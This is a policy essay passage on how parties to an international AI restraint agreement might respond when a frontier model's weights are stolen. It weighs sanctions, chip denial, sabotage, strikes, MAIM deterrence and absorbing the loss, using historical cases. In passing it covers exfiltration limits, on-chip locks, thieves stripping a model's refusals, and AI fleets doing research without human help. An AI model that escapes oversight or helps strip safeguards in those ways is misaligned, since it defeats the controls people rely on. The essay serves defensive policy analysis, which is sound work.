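North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the UN Security Council banned the sale of heavy weapons, luxury goods, and nuclear and missile technology to North Korea. The country carried out five more tests between 2009 and 2017. In 2016 and 2017 the Council banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year.

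The later sanctions hurt North Korea. China, which accounts for more than 90% of the country's trade, enforced them for a time, and its imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018, according to Chinese customs figures. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return for relief from most of these sanctions. Trump refused, and the talks collapsed.

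Enforcement then weakened. China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in May 2022, and in March 2024 Russia blocked the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads. Sanctions may have kept the arsenal smaller or slowed its construction, but they did not end the programme.

A weight theft by North Korea would be hard to deter or punish with sanctions. The country has skilled hackers, and the FBI held it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. It has already lost most of the trade and finance that sanctions can take away, so the threat of more sanctions adds little deterrence. Much of what it could still lose is trade with China.

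The Hanoi offer suggests that a heavily sanctioned state may do more to get relief from existing sanctions than to avoid a new one. The parties could offer to ease some sanctions if the state let inspectors watch its computers and promised not to pass the file on. That might change its conduct, but it would also reward the theft and could encourage others to steal weights to bargain with.

### When one party trades heavily with the thief

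If North Korea were the thief, China would bear nearly the whole cost of new trade sanctions and the United States almost none. China would also have to consider the risk of instability on its border. If the thief were a close American partner, Washington would have more leverage but also more reason not to use it, because the dependence that makes a threat effective often gives the party making it something to lose.

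The repeated game can show how this might break up the agreement. Suppose joint sanctions raise the value of restraint from 2 to 3 for each of two parties, but reduce their combined payoff by 0.8 per period. If the other payoffs are unchanged and the discount factor is 0.7, each party stays in the agreement if its threshold is below 0.7.

| How the cost falls | Cost to the heavy trader | Cost to the other party | Heavy trader's threshold | Other party's threshold |
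|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| According to trade | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| According to trade, with compensation of 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The total cost is the same in every row. When it falls mostly on one party, that party would rather resume development than keep bearing it, even though the sanctions benefit the two parties combined. Modest compensation from the other party keeps both in the agreement. This could be money, cheaper energy or easier access to markets.

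The heavy trader would probably stop enforcing the sanctions before it gave up the whole agreement. It might let goods cross the border unrecorded, or take months to investigate a shipping company. That would help the thief, but restraint could survive if the other parties treated it as a trade dispute. If the agreement made sanctions as binding as the training limit, each lapse would count as a breach and give an excuse to any party that wanted to leave. The parties would do better to keep the two obligations separate, with milder consequences for weak enforcement of sanctions.

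Sanctions also hurt countries that have no part in the dispute. The American chip rule of November requires licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because chips sent there might end up in China. China's foreign ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have since been approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. A coalition that punished a thief's suppliers in the same way would need these countries' help to find hidden chips while also reducing their business.

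Martin (1992) found in *Coercive Cooperation* that governments get more help with sanctions when the country leading them visibly accepts costs of its own and an international institution backs the measures. Accepting such costs is also how sanctions could best reassure the parties to the agreement. A government that gives up valuable trade to defend the agreement is unlikely to be planning to leave it, whereas a government that is planning to leave could still condemn the thief. The United States has almost no trade with North Korea to give up, so its clearest signal would be to pay part of what sanctions cost China.

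## Can a stolen model be contained or disabled?

Containment limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, so unlike sanctions, it can work without persuading the thief to cooperate. To use the model, the thief needs a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. The parties can rarely find and delete every copy, because a copy costs almost nothing to make and fits on a single drive. They have a better chance of limiting the thief's access to chips, which are expensive, hard to make and come from a few suppliers.

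### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, and some did. But people were also passing the weights directly between computers, so no single website could stop them from spreading. By 10 March a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version of LLaMA on a laptop.

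Meta's leaked LLaMA model soon lost most of its value. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and in July Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Under a freeze, no better model would replace a leaked one.

A frontier model is harder to run than LLaMA was. The trillion-weight model in the earlier illustration needs 16 H100s, so most people who downloaded it could not run it on their own hardware. They would have to rent chips, which gives the parties a way to stop them.

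### Hosting services, rented computing and new chips

The mildest measure is to ask hosting services to remove the file. This reduces the number of people who get a published model, and it works best in the first hours, before copies spread. It has no effect on a government that keeps the file to itself.

Closing the thief's accounts with cloud companies does more, and it can take effect the same day. It would cut the number of copies from 3,125 to 1,250 for the thief in the earlier illustration that rented 30,000 chips. A small firm or criminal group with no chips of its own might be unable to run the model until it found another supplier. But this works only while every large provider cooperates, and a thief can rent through front companies, much as the distillers used fraudulent accounts.

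The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let outsiders keep renting chips in the parties' data centres, under monitoring designed to catch forbidden training. A thief could therefore run stolen weights there without breaking any rule the monitors enforce. The notes to the draft mention a stricter option, banning outsiders from renting the parties' chips altogether.

Denying the thief new chips works more slowly but can last for years. Under the draft, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to anyone outside the agreement. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. MIRI thinks outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. Because the parties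 would already be denying chips to outsiders before any theft, they would not have to negotiate this response while each wondered whether the others were about to leave.

Denying a thief new chips doesn't take away the ones it already has. Suppose a thief with 20,000 chips loses 15% of them each year to breakdowns. After five years it has about 8,900 left and can run 550 copies of the model instead of 1,250. But if it has meanwhile learned to run each copy on a third as many chips, it can run more copies than it could at the start. The thief can also smuggle in more chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A fifth of the lower figure, or 20,000 chips, would double the thief's original stock.

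Denying chips to a thief therefore works best when the thief is a mid-sized organization that needs many more of them to train a successor model. It does little against a state with its own chip industry, or against a group that wants one copy of the model to help design a pathogen.

Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger version, in which new chips would carry locks that need regular approval from several parties. The parties could disable a thief's chips by withholding approval. They cite an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop, but it assumes a state that might tamper with its chips in secret and would face serious consequences if caught. A thief already under heavy sanctions has less to fear from being caught, so the locks would have to be harder to break.

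### Protecting the weights before a theft

Some technical limits work only if the owner puts them in place before the theft. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. They also propose limiting the data flowing into and out of a group of chips to prevent forbidden training across several sites, which needs far more data traffic than answering questions in text.

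The same limit would slow a theft. If a data centre could send out only one megabyte per second, it could still send over 100,000 words of text every second, but a 1,000-gigabyte file would take more than 11 days to leave. That would give the owner a reasonable chance of noticing, although an employee could still carry the file out on a drive.

Keeping the weights in one place would be costly for companies that serve customers from many data centres. It also conflicts with another part of the MIRI draft, which would let the coalition's technical body ask for copies of any model trained under its monitoring, including the finished version. That would cover an existing frontier model if its owner trained it further within the limits. Each copy would give thieves another target, and the parties could avoid this by having inspectors test models where they are.

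Developers could also encrypt the weights so that only particular chips can unlock them. A thief would then need those chips, or the secret keys inside them, as well as the file. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. They think engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until then, encryption would mainly stop criminals. If a thief obtains an unencrypted copy, every copy made from it is also unprotected.

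### Sabotage, seizure and military strikes

If denial isn't enough, the parties could attack the thief's computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes options that range from secretly degrading a rival's training to openly disrupting its data centres. Deleting or corrupting the stolen file would achieve little, because the thief could restore it from a backup. *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) similarly says that developers who discover interference with training can return to the last good version.

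Sabotage that destroys hardware has longer-lasting effects, but it rarely reaches all of the hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have, according to a MIRI essay by David Abecassis. If sabotage destroyed 11% of a thief's chips, a four-month training run would take about two weeks longer. Abecassis also reports that players in two tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not yet seen them halt development, even with physical attacks.

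Police can seize chips inside the parties' territory or in a country that cooperates, which makes seizure a good response to a criminal group or a small firm. The parties could also intercept chips on their way to the thief. Taking chips from a data centre in an unwilling state would require an invasion or a raid, which might also spread the model further. If Chinese forces raided a site that held a stolen American model, China could end up with the weights. The MIRI draft requires supervision when a party destroys chips, and the parties would need a similar rule for any drives they seized.

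Military strikes could destroy the most hardware at once. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that underground ones can take three to five times as long to build. The time a strike gains depends largely on whether the thief can replace its chips. A thief with a supplier might recover within a year.

Suppose a strike destroys 15,000 of a thief's 20,000 chips and the parties prevent the thief from buying more. A training run that would have taken four months would take sixteen. In the earlier illustration, the thief's breakout time would rise from eight months to twenty, even if its research continued at the same speed. But the remaining 5,000 chips could still run 312 copies of the stolen model, which may be enough for cyberattacks.

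The thief could also spread those chips across dozens of buildings. Separate copies of the model don't need to communicate, so a thief that only wants to run it loses little by dispersing the chips. Training is harder to disperse because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, although Scher and Thiergart expect improved methods to make it easier. Attacking hardware is therefore a much better way to delay the training of a successor than to stop the use of the stolen model.

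### How long past attacks delayed their targets

Nobody has publicly attacked a data centre to stop a stolen model, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. France never rebuilt it. In 1991 Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid, saying it had made that year's war against Iraq easier.

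The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) was less favourable in *Revisiting Osirak*, arguing that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for weapons and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined programme. By 1991 that programme had brought Iraq close to building a bomb. After losing a reactor that depended on a foreign supplier, Iraq had turned to enriching uranium itself. A thief that lost its chips might similarly put more effort into training methods that need fewer of them.

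Estimates of Stuxnet's effect differ just as much. The worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Officials in the Obama administration told The New York Times that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found that any setback was temporary and that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the same period. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

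In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in nine days later. Trump declared the main enrichment sites obliterated. According to a leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that the delay was one to two years. International inspectors could not establish what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

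The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a much larger war. The first strikes had therefore gained them about eight months. The delay from the second campaign is harder to isolate, because the war damaged far more than the nuclear programme.

An AI thief would be easier to delay than Iran in one way, because Iran could make its own centrifuges but few countries could make replacement AI chips. However, weights are much easier to hide than uranium, and a thief that still has them doesn't have to start over.

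### What Article XII would allow

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets parties take what it calls protective actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure and military attacks on AI hardware. A party may act on credible evidence of "activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence) that violate the agreement's main limits. The article applies to outsiders as well as parties.

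The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it should be a last resort. Except in emergencies, the parties should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting party must publicly identify its target and the conditions under which it will stop. The agreement's executive council then reviews the action. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

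Scher and colleagues define ASI as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Running a stolen model below that level is therefore not deploying ASI, and it does not automatically count as an attempt to develop ASI. Another clause presumes such an attempt, but only for unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits.

Article XII authorises protective actions only when there is both a violation and an aim of developing or deploying ASI, and a later paragraph strictly limits the actions to preventing ASI. There is some basis for a broader reading, because the article begins by recognising a threat from "other Dangerous AI Activities", a term that covers earlier steps towards superintelligence. A thief with a large unregistered cluster would also be violating the rules on chips, if those rules applied to it.

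| What the thief does | Does Article XII allow protective actions? |
|---|---|
| Runs the model for ordinary commercial work | No |
| Uses it for cyberattacks or to design a pathogen | No |
| Sells or publishes the weights | Probably not, unless it is knowingly helping an ASI project |
| Uses it to find better ways of training AI | Yes, if credible evidence shows that the aim is ASI |
| Trains it further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Yes, because the draft presumes the aim |
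| Trains a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Yes, for the same reason |

Article XII therefore does not cover most of the immediate harm that a small thief could do. The parties could still close accounts and withhold chips without invoking it, and a state under attack would keep its ordinary right to self-defence. But the article would not justify bombing a data centre merely because it held stolen weights.

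That narrowness would keep a party from using every theft as a pretext for war. The difficult case is a thief that uses the model for AI research, because the parties would have to work out from a distance what thousands of conversations inside a foreign data centre were about. A thief with enough chips could also pass the limit on further training within hours, so the forbidden training might be over before the parties had proof of it.

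### The law on force

Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Copying a file is theft or espionage, not an armed attack. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The traditional test, from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Using force against a thief that is a year away from a better model would hardly meet that test.

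Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues argue that AI threats could develop so fast that self-defence requires acting earlier. That argument is strongest when superintelligence is close, and weakest when a thief is only running a model that the parties use every day.

Under Article XII, the parties would agree not to treat each other's protective actions as aggression. This could prevent a strike on a thief from turning into a conflict between the United States and China. The article would not take away the rights of a state that never joined, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations override those under its other treaties. The Security Council could authorise force, but Russia, France or Britain could veto the decision even if the United States and China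 agreed. Governments disagree about when cyber sabotage counts as a use of force, which is one reason to expect them to try sabotage first.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The parties might not have to attack if threatening to do so were enough. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return.

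The argument is that other states would have reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. If the rival kept control of the AI, it might dominate them, and if it lost control, the AI might destroy them. Large data centres are also hard to protect, so a government that understood this would expect to lose its project to sabotage and might not start it.

To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes. They also want data centres built far from cities, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

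One example of an escalation ladder for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) puts the theft of model weights on the same rung as covert attacks on training. So although MAIM gives the parties to a restraint agreement a way to threaten a thief, a state that stole their weights could claim that it was only preventing them from getting too far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that theft could help China stay competitive with the United States.

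Critics doubt that states could detect a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government that misreads a rival's plans might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

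Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states don't need a perfectly precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. They also name one activity that would clearly justify sabotage, the use of a huge fleet of AIs to design the next generation without human help. By most forecasts, they say, such a fleet would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

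Stolen weights weaken this reply. A thief could put 1,250 copies of a frontier model to work on AI research without training anything. If the model were good enough to work without people, the thief could do this within days of getting it running. From outside, the thief's data centre might look the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

The second criticism concerns escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American project was too dangerous, and the United States might not believe China's threats. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that a known sequence of steps gives both sides a chance to back down. That is a good answer for two rivals in a race, but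 parties that have already agreed to stop would add a new danger by threatening war over a stolen model that posed a limited threat.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that developers could escape sabotage by dispersing their work or moving it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier development still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. Their reply is persuasive for a thief that wants to train a successor, but it doesn't apply to one that runs a few dozen copies of the stolen model on scattered machines.

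In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later estimated the probability of each step in the argument, using the example of China sabotaging an American lead. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the threat in his example comes from a great power. A coalition of the United States and China would have a much better chance against a smaller thief.

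MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. After a theft, this would mean threatening to act if the thief built a large new cluster, whatever its stated purpose. Construction is easier to see from abroad, and the threat would come before the thief had spent all the money.

### A thief with nuclear weapons

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1981, and neither did Iran when Stuxnet struck or when the bombing began in 2025. A nuclear-armed thief could threaten far worse retaliation. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflicts. The parties could hardly risk such a conflict over a model that many of their own companies use, although they might consider it if they believed the thief was about to build something that could kill everyone.

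The risk would also fall unevenly on the parties. An American strike on North Korea could bring war to China's border, and South Korea and Japan are within range of North Korean missiles. Beijing might prefer to tolerate the stolen model, and if Washington attacked anyway, the dispute could damage the agreement more than the theft did. Requiring both governments to approve any physical attack would reduce that danger, but Article XII as drafted lets one party act alone.

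The parties can still deny chips to a nuclear power and close its accounts, and they might be able to use covert sabotage if they accept the risk of discovery. These measures would work quite well against North Korea, which depends on smuggling for advanced chips, as long as China policed its border. Russia has a larger economy and more ways around export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' development or stealing their best models. Trying to cut such a country off from AI completely could therefore make it more dangerous.

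Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-driven conflict by making the country's AI industry and infrastructure harder to disrupt. Both approaches would leave the weights with a nuclear-armed thief but reduce what it could gain by using them.

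## When can the parties absorb the loss and carry on?

Absorbing a theft can harm the parties much less than a trade war or a military strike would, and they don't have to negotiate a new cap. But it works only if, after the theft, every party still prefers the agreement to racing.

The repeated game gives a rough idea of how large that loss can be. Parties with δ = 0.7 stay as long as mutual restraint is worth at least 2.5 to each. It was worth 4 before the theft, so they can absorb a loss of up to 1.5. A theft that lowers this value by 0.8 is therefore bounded, but a second one of the same size would reduce it to 2.4 and end the agreement. Parties that foresee a second theft might leave before it happens. After the first, they would stay only if the chance of a second were no more than 20% per period.

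Governments can investigate what determines these payoffs, even though they can't look up the payoffs themselves. A loss is likely to be limited if the thief has few chips, the model can't do serious harm by itself or greatly speed up AI research, another theft is unlikely, and the parties would still have enough warning of a breakout.

### Checking whether a loss is bounded

The parties could estimate how many chips the thief has from sales records, customs data, satellite images of data centres and electricity use. Because small clusters are hard to find, they should count the chips the thief could plausibly have bought or rented as well as those they have located. If the total is high, they would have to cut off the thief's chip supply and access to rented computing before they could treat the loss as bounded. Even this would not be enough if the thief already owned enough chips to train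 a successor.

The owner still has the original model, so the parties can test what harm it can do. They should test a version with refusals removed and good software tools added, since a competent thief would soon have one. Testers could measure whether the model can break into replicas of real networks unaided, or how much further novices get with the laboratory steps for making a pathogen when they have its help. If the model proves dangerous even when only a few copies are running, the thief's shortage of chips does little to limit the risk, and the parties can't treat the loss as bounded until they have a working defence against that harm.

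The parties would need a controlled trial to measure how much the stolen model speeds up AI research. They could give comparable teams the same research tasks and as few chips as the thief has. Some teams would use the stolen model, and others would use the best model the thief could have obtained legally. The difference in their results would show how much the theft added. This would be stronger evidence than the existing estimates, which rely on self-reports. If the gain were large, the parties might still be able to absorb the loss, but they would have to recalculate the breakout time.

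Estimating the chance of another theft is harder. The parties can work out how the thief got in, close that route, and pay a skilled team to try to steal the weights again. If they can't find the route, they should assume it is still open, and they need to secure the remaining models before promising each other to carry on as normal.

Warning time is the breakout time left after the parties have noticed the danger and acted on it. Suppose the thief needs eight months. If the parties take three months to discover the theft, one to confirm that the thief is preparing a successor and two to agree on a response and carry it out, they have two months to spare. If discovery takes six months, they are a month too late. The parties get more notice if the thief has to build a data centre, and may get almost none if it already has a suitable cluster. Finke cites twelve months as the fastest planned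 construction time for a gigawatt-scale site, although one frontier data centre took only about four.

The parties' warning time depends on whichever outsider is closest to a breakout. If a theft cuts a small firm's breakout time from ten years to three, but another country was already two years away, the parties have one more outsider to watch and the earliest likely breakout is no closer.

### What the parties can do without changing their limits

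Since the limits mainly govern training, the parties can let defenders use the stolen model. They could offer it to people who maintain widely used software, and to hospitals, banks, power companies and firms that make DNA to order. Access would run through the owner's servers, so no more copies of the weights would need to be shared. Defenders could use the model to look for the flaws that the thief is likely to find with it, and fix them first.

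Defenders outside the agreement need access too. A thief that finds the parties' networks well protected may attack a country that never joined, and that country might respond by seeking its own frontier model.

At the same time, the owner can move the weights to fewer and better-guarded sites, and intelligence services can watch the thief's chip purchases, recruitment and construction. All of this costs money, but none of it creates a more capable model. The outcome depends on whether defenders can fix the flaws faster than the thief can exploit them. In 2017, the victims of another stolen digital tool had nearly two months' notice, and many still failed to act.

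### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. In January 2017 the group published screenshots of a collection that included EternalBlue. Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, points out that the NSA then had warning that the whole collection could become public at any time.

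The NSA told Microsoft about the leak but did not tell the public, according to International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the stolen tool, EternalBlue, on 14 April, and on 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 230,000 machines, according to Virus Bulletin (2018). The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, which had not needed to steal the tool.

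England's National Health Service (NHS) was among the worst affected. The attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) explains why a patch that had been available for 59 days did not prevent this. The NHS's technology agency had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. The agency had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and passed none of them, but the agency had no power to make them improve.

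Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, so their owners could have installed the patch. About 5% of the service's equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft released a patch only after the attack. Some of that equipment was built into machines such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves. But the National Audit Office also found that properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations. A security researcher limited the damage by finding a way to stop the program on the first evening.

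The NSA had done roughly what a government absorbing a theft should do when it warned Microsoft, the one company that could fix the flaw. But Microsoft could not make its customers install the patch. Parties to an AI agreement would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. EternalBlue needed one main fix, whereas a stolen model that is good at hacking might find hundreds of flaws in different products. Each fix could also help attackers, who often compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

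The parties would therefore need to check that important organisations had installed the fixes, and be able to compel the rest to install them. They should also isolate old equipment before a theft. Until they have done both, they should count a flaw as closed only when the exposed machines are safe, rather than when the patch comes out.

### How much spies sped up the Soviet bomb

Nuclear history is a longer test of what happens when secrets leak. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of that design on 29 August 1949.

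*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The staff reasoned that the American programme would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years.

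Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can reliably quantify how much espionage helped the Soviet bomb project, because Soviet scientists repeated the work independently. According to The New York Review of Books, they checked everything because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was accurate. Wellerstein adds that most of the work of making a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviet Union had to solve most of the problems in that work itself.

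The timetable supports him. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian recounts that the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had promised a bomb in 1947. His team then had to shut down its first plutonium reactor for a year, and it produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. A search party in defeated Germany had found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building an experimental reactor. That find alone may have saved nearly as much time as the low estimate for all the spies. Holloway still thinks the Soviet Union would have moved more slowly without the spies.

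Stolen secrets were also of little help with the next weapon. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet officials gave them to one of two research groups. The ideas turned out to be misleading, according to the New York Review of Books. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. A thief with today's best AI model may likewise be no closer to knowing how to build the next one, although the model, unlike a stolen document, could help with the research.

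The American record on warning time is worse. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had secured 97% of the world's known uranium and told Congress in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. The historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that uranium proved fairly plentiful once people looked for it, and that Groves had not reckoned with Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet test and mid-1950 as the earliest. The test came eleven months later, in about half the time that even the earliest date allowed.

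The victims also did not know how much they had lost. Groves's security officers caught none of the spies at Los Alamos, and historians did not identify a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). Parties that discover one theft of weights should therefore plan for the possibility that they have missed others.

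The United States responded to the Soviet bomb with a new weapons programme instead of absorbing the loss. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed, President Truman announced that the country would develop a hydrogen bomb. Stalin approved the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme within a month. The two countries had no restraint agreement to protect, but the speed of Stalin's response is a reason to be wary of answering a theft with a new weapons programme.

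### A. Q. Khan's centrifuges

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 1974 he spent about two weeks translating secret German centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copies of the designs and a list of the companies that made the parts.

Pakistan needed about ten years before it could enrich uranium for weapons, and it tested its first bombs in 1998. The designs spared it much research, but its engineers still had to buy or make thousands of delicate parts and learn to run them together. During those years, other governments could have done much more to cut off its supplies.

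Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because it wanted to follow his activities. Khan's network went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before American and British intelligence exposed it in 2003. The centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged in Iran were derived from one of the stolen designs.

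A theft that seemed to benefit one country thus became a problem in three more. If the parties to an AI agreement choose to watch a thief, they should decide beforehand what would make them intervene, including an attempt to pass on the stolen weights. They would have far less time to act than those watching Khan did, because his customers needed shipments of machinery, whereas weights can simply be downloaded.

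### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States the heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had been in force for only four years. The treaty's members saw a country outside it acquire what they had promised to forgo, with help from two of the members.

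None of them left over it. West Germany and Italy ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, although each could have built a bomb more easily than most countries. The main exporters of nuclear technology, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London in 1975. In 1978 they published common rules requiring inspections and a promise of peaceful use for listed exports. France took part even though it did not join the treaty until 1992.

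This is the best precedent for absorbing a loss while making the next one harder. The treaty's members kept their obligations unchanged and tightened controls on the supply of materials. The French example suggests that a country that makes AI chips or chipmaking equipment could help enforce export rules without accepting limits on its own AI development.

The loss was easier to absorb because India did not test again until 1998 and few of the treaty's members felt directly threatened by India. American security guarantees gave West Germany and Japan another reason to do without the bomb. Pakistan, which did feel threatened, was also outside the treaty and accelerated its own programme. The new rules did not stop Pakistan, partly because Khan's buyers ordered individual components that were not on the list.

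### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Stolen bomb designs were harmless until their new owners had enough plutonium or enriched uranium, which took years to produce. Stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto enough chips, which it may already own. The thief can also run the model to check that the weights are real, while Stalin's scientists had to wonder whether their stolen information was false.

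The nuclear comparison fits much better for training a successor model, which takes a large cluster, skilled staff and months of work. The parties may be in a stronger position than Groves was, because a rival could find new uranium deposits but has no equivalent way to get advanced chips. However, better training methods can let the thief do more with the chips it already has. Nuclear history therefore gives some support for absorbing a theft when the main fear is a breakout. When the main fear is what the thief can do with the stolen model right away, WannaCry is the better comparison, and it gives less reason to think the parties can absorb the loss.

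### Small losses that add up

Tolerating one theft could encourage others. A government that sees a thief keep a model without losing much may try the same, and the parties may find each new theft too small to justify a crisis. But each theft can still reduce the time they have to stop a breakout, until one no bigger than the others leaves them too little. Khan's customers and the second theft in the repeated game both illustrate this problem.

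The parties could decide when to carry on by setting in advance a limit on the total warning time they are willing to lose. Losses would count from the day they signed, so the total would not reset after each theft. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for basing an agreement on time. It limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

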